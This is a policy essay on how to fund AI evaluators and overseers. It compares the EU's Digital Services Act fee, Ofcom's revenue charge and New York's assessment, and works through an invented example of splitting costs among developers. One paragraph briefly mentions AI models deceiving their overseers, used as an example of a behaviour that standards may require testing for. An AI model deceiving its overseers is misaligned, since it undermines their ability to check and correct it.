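- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools and could lend engineers to build them. An engineering group such as MLCommons, which runs common benchmarks for AI systems, could manage the work.
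- Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research organisation with decades of experience in classified work, could team up with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil and political rights.

Each company would also make a multiyear agreement that covered both its payments and access to its models, including ones it hadn't released.

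The design uses industry money to pay for the computers that run tests. The money seems to do the least harm there, because a computer has no opinions for a funder to influence. Evaluations would also be easier to compare, since everyone would use the same equipment.

But the available tools may determine what the standards mean in practice. Suppose the standards require that a model not deceive its overseers, and the shared tools include forty tests of hacking but none of deception. The evaluators could report plenty about hacking but very little about deception, even though no company had influenced the wording of the standards. To prevent this, the people who write the standards would need to choose which tools the companies pay for. They would also need some money of their own for tests the companies would rather not have.

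The engineers borrowed from the companies are a related problem, because they would learn how the tests work and then go back to employers that want to pass. It would be safer to have the engineers build the software that runs the tests while somebody else writes the questions and keeps them secret.

Money with no connection to AI companies is also hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues want no dollar generated by an AI company to influence the standards. Taken literally, that would exclude gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff, grants from the OpenAI Foundation and a small part of ordinary tax revenue. A more practical test is whether the payer can stop paying after a result it dislikes. Taxes and a single large endowment pass that test, but a founder's yearly gift doesn't.

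The drawback of tying money to access is that a company that leaves withdraws both. The danger is greatest when the agreements end. If five companies signed three-year agreements on the same day, the evaluators would risk losing access to all the models and all the industry's money every third year. Staggering the dates would help, and a law requiring access and payment would help more. The design also doesn't specify who would pay the evaluators, who have the most to fear from an angry developer.

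### The EU's supervisory fee

The European Union already has a charge that follows several of these rules. Its Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest of them and charges them for it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the calculation:

1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year and publishes the details by June 30.
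2. It divides the total among the services according to how many people in the EU use each one every month, and for how much of the year the service was under supervision.
3. It cuts any company's bill that exceeds 0.05% of the company's worldwide profit in the previous financial year. If the company belongs to a group, the group's profit counts.
4. It charges the missing amount to the companies that are still below their limits, and repeats this until it has covered the whole cost.
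5. The companies pay by the end of December, before the year that the money will cover.

The companies can comment on their bills but don't negotiate them. In 2023 the Commission sent TikTok a provisional figure on September 29, received its comments on October 12 and decided on November 27. The Commission gave TikTok nothing in return comparable to the FDA's commitment letter.

The system has collected money reliably, even from companies in conflict with the Commission. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the total charged in 2025 at €54.8 million. On December 5 of that year, the Commission announced its first fine under the act, €120 million against the social network X. Every company that owed a fee still paid on time that month, including several that were suing over earlier bills.

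In 2025 the Commission spent €46.1 million on the act, of which €42.6 million qualified for payment from fees. The EU's general budget paid for the rest, such as guidelines on protecting children online and help with enforcement against smaller companies. These limits on what the fee can fund are much milder than those in the early American drug fee laws, because the fee can pay for investigating the companies that pay it.

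The Commission had expected to spend €58.2 million from fees in 2025, but it hired staff later than planned and spent less on outside services. That left a €15.7 million surplus, which it has to subtract from a later year's bill, so it can't build up a reserve. Collecting fees a year ahead provides some of the benefit of a reserve, since the Commission starts each year with all of that year's fees.

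### Large companies that owe nothing

The weakest part of the EU's formula is the profit limit. A company that loses money has a limit of zero, and its competitors have to pay its share. Amazon took in $514 billion in revenue in 2022 but lost $2.7 billion, so under the formula it should have owed nothing for 2023. Meta and TikTok complained that the method burdened profitable companies while exempting loss-making platforms with many users, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025).

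They have a point, because a platform doesn't become easier to supervise when it loses money. The limit also makes the Commission more dependent on the profitable companies. Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That was about 19% of the year's total fees, a larger share than Washington Mutual contributed to its supervisor's budget. But Meta can't switch to a different supervisor for its European users, so the Commission has much less reason to fear losing the money.

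This flaw may soon matter for AI. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The act now covers 28 such services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the annual fee among their duties, along with assessing risks and paying for independent audits.

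For fee purposes, supervision starts four months after the designation, so ChatGPT's bill for 2026 will cover at most a day or so. Its first full bill is due in 2027 and will depend on OpenAI's profit in 2026. If OpenAI made a loss that year, it would owe nothing, and companies such as Google would pay to supervise one of their main competitors.

### Meta and TikTok go to court

Meta and TikTok also challenged the fee's legal basis, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled their bills for 2023. The Commission had counted users with estimates from two data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and described its method in an annex to each company's bill. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the court accepted that the Commission could use one common method for every company. But it ruled that the method was an essential part of the fee, so it belonged in a formal regulation,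 to which the European Parliament and the member states' governments could object.

The court didn't decide whether the profit limit was lawful, or whether the Commission could charge some companies for amounts that others didn't owe. The rulings left the platforms' main complaints unresolved (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*).

The companies didn't get their money back. The EU General Court reasoned that they still owed a fee for 2023, and that immediate refunds to them and others with similar cases could leave the Commission unable to pay for supervision. It kept the old bills in force until the Commission corrected the procedure, but for no more than 12 months after the rulings became final. An AI law could include the same protection from the start, so that a successful challenge to the fee formula could change who pays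 without the overseer running out of money.

The Commission appealed the Meta ruling on November 20, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. It also appealed the TikTok ruling. The 12 months don't begin until those cases end. The European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its estimate for the next fees under the 2023 regulation.

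By the end of March 2026 the dispute had spread to 11 pending cases over the fees for 2023 to 2025, from companies including Google, Amazon and the German retailer Zalando. Several of the new cases challenge the use of a whole group's profit and the way the Commission counts users, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). These companies can easily afford the fee, so they may care about the principle or about what their competitors pay. Either way, a formula with several adjustable parts gives them more to sue over.

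### Ofcom's charge on revenue

Britain avoids the problem of loss-making companies by charging according to revenue. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, and the companies it regulates start paying for this work in the 2026–27 financial year. Companies pay if they earn at least £250 million a year worldwide from services the act covers, unless less than £10 million of that comes from Britain.

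Ofcom works out its costs and then charges every payer the same percentage of revenue. It expected the rate to be 0.02% to 0.03%. A platform with revenue of £2 billion would owe £400,000 to £600,000, even in a year when it made a loss and owed the EU nothing. The total depends on Ofcom's costs, so Ofcom gains nothing when the platforms grow. If their revenue doubles and its costs stay the same, the percentage halves.

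Revenue is harder to hide than profit, which a company can reduce by paying more to its own subsidiaries. But companies can still argue over which revenue counts. If a search engine puts an AI answer above its advertisements, it isn't obvious how much of the advertising money comes from AI. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a developer could train a very capable model before it had many customers.

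Ofcom needed staff for years before it could charge the platforms fees. It paid for its preparations with income from radio licences and will recover the money from the platforms later. A new AI overseer would need similar start-up funding, or it would have to begin work with whatever the companies chose to lend it.

### Dividing $200 million among five developers

Suppose an AI overseer costs $200 million a year and five developers share the bill. The names and figures below are invented. Alder is a technology giant that earns most of its money from other products. Cedar sells only AI and trains models as large as Alder's, but it is losing money. Each developer's bill is

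$200 million × the developer's figure ÷ the total for all five

where the figure can be revenue, profit or the computing power used to train models. A loss counts as zero profit.

| Developer | Revenue | Profit | Training compute (10²⁷ operations) | Bill by revenue | Bill by profit | Bill by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $300 billion | $90 billion | 30 | $120 million | $180 million | $60 million |
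| Birch | $100 billion | $8 billion | 25 | $40 million | $16 million | $50 million |
| Cedar | $60 billion | −$10 billion | 30 | $24 million | $0 | $60 million |
| Dogwood | $30 billion | $2 billion | 10 | $12 million | $4 million | $20 million |
| Elm | $10 billion | −$3 billion | 5 | $4 million | $0 | $10 million |

Alder pays 90% of the budget if the law splits it among companies in proportion to their profit, 60% if it uses revenue, and 30% if it uses compute. Cedar, whose models may need just as much testing, pays nothing, 12% and 30% under the same three rules.

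If Alder left, the other four would have to raise the whole $200 million. Their bills would be 1.43 times the old amount under the compute formula and 2.5 times under the revenue formula. Under the profit formula they would be 10 times the old amount, with Birch paying $160 million and Dogwood $40 million. If Alder made a loss one year, the others' bills would increase just as much under the profit formula, even if Alder kept training and selling models as before. The loss would not change their bills under the other two formulas.

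At least the overseer's total is fixed, like Regulator A's. If the law instead fixed the rate at 0.04% of revenue, each company's first bill would match the revenue column, but the overseer would lose $120 million if Alder left.

The EU's profit limit would leave the overseer here $150 million short. The three profitable developers earn $100 billion between them, so a limit of 0.05% would raise only $50 million, and there would be nobody else to charge. The limit works in Europe because the total to be raised is small and the payers include some of the world's most profitable companies. Alphabet's 2025 profit alone would allow a fee covering roughly the whole €54.8 million.

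Suppose the law divides the cost by revenue but caps each company's share at 25%, which is $50 million. If the other companies have to cover the difference, Alder, Birch and Cedar each pay $50 million, Dogwood pays $37.5 million and Elm pays $12.5 million. Elm's bill more than triples, from $4 million, so that the overseer can depend less on Alder, a company 30 times Elm's size. If taxpayers cover the difference instead, Elm still pays $4 million, but the legislature has to find $70 million a year and could refuse.

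The choice of formula also affects how large a reserve the overseer needs. Suppose Alder withholds its payment for a year while it sues. A reserve of 14 weeks' costs, the most the FDA may keep, would be about $54 million. That would replace nearly all of the missing payment under the compute formula, but less than half of it under the revenue formula.

Compute looks best on these numbers, but it would be the hardest to measure. Public companies' revenue appears in audited accounts, but nobody audits training compute. Developers would argue over whether to count failed runs, small experiments and the compute one model uses to generate training data for another. The charge is at least too small to discourage training, because $2 million for each 10²⁷ operations is far less than the chips cost to run.

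A compromise would split half the bill in proportion to revenue and half in proportion to compute. Alder would pay $90 million, Birch $45 million, Cedar $42 million, Dogwood $16 million and Elm $7 million. With so few payers, the largest will be important under any reasonable formula. Alder would still supply 45% of the money under this one, so the overseer would need the other protections too.

### How New York's charge measures up

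New York's assessment follows the rules about collecting money better than the rules about protecting and spending it.

| Rule | Does New York follow it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No negotiation over the amount | Yes | The Department of Financial Services divides up its own costs |
| Payment as a condition of operating | Partly | Developers must pay in order to operate, but the penalty for not paying is weak |
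| No expiry date | Yes | The charge continues until a legislature or court ends it |
| Pooled money | Yes | No developer pays for its own examination |
| Freedom to spend on enforcement and monitoring | Partly | The money covers the office's duties, which don't include testing models or suing developers |
| A reserve | No | The charge covers operating expenses |
| A limit on reliance on one payer | No | The law doesn't even settle how to divide the shares |
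| A public majority on the board | Doesn't apply | A superintendent chosen by the governor runs the department |
| Published meetings | No | The law has no special rule about meetings with developers |

The office could fix some of these gaps itself, because the New York State Senate gave it power to write rules. The most urgent gap is the method for setting the shares. If the office put that method in a formal rule before sending the first bills, it would avoid the mistake that made the European Commission lose its case against TikTok. The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed their ownership statements, and it could choose to publish a list of its meetings with developers too.

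The office could try to bill developers a year in advance, as the Commission does, but developers might object that the law lets it charge only for operating expenses. A proper reserve probably requires a change in the law. The office can publicly recommend one in its yearly reports to the legislature, but those begin in 2028, after it has operated for a year without a reserve.
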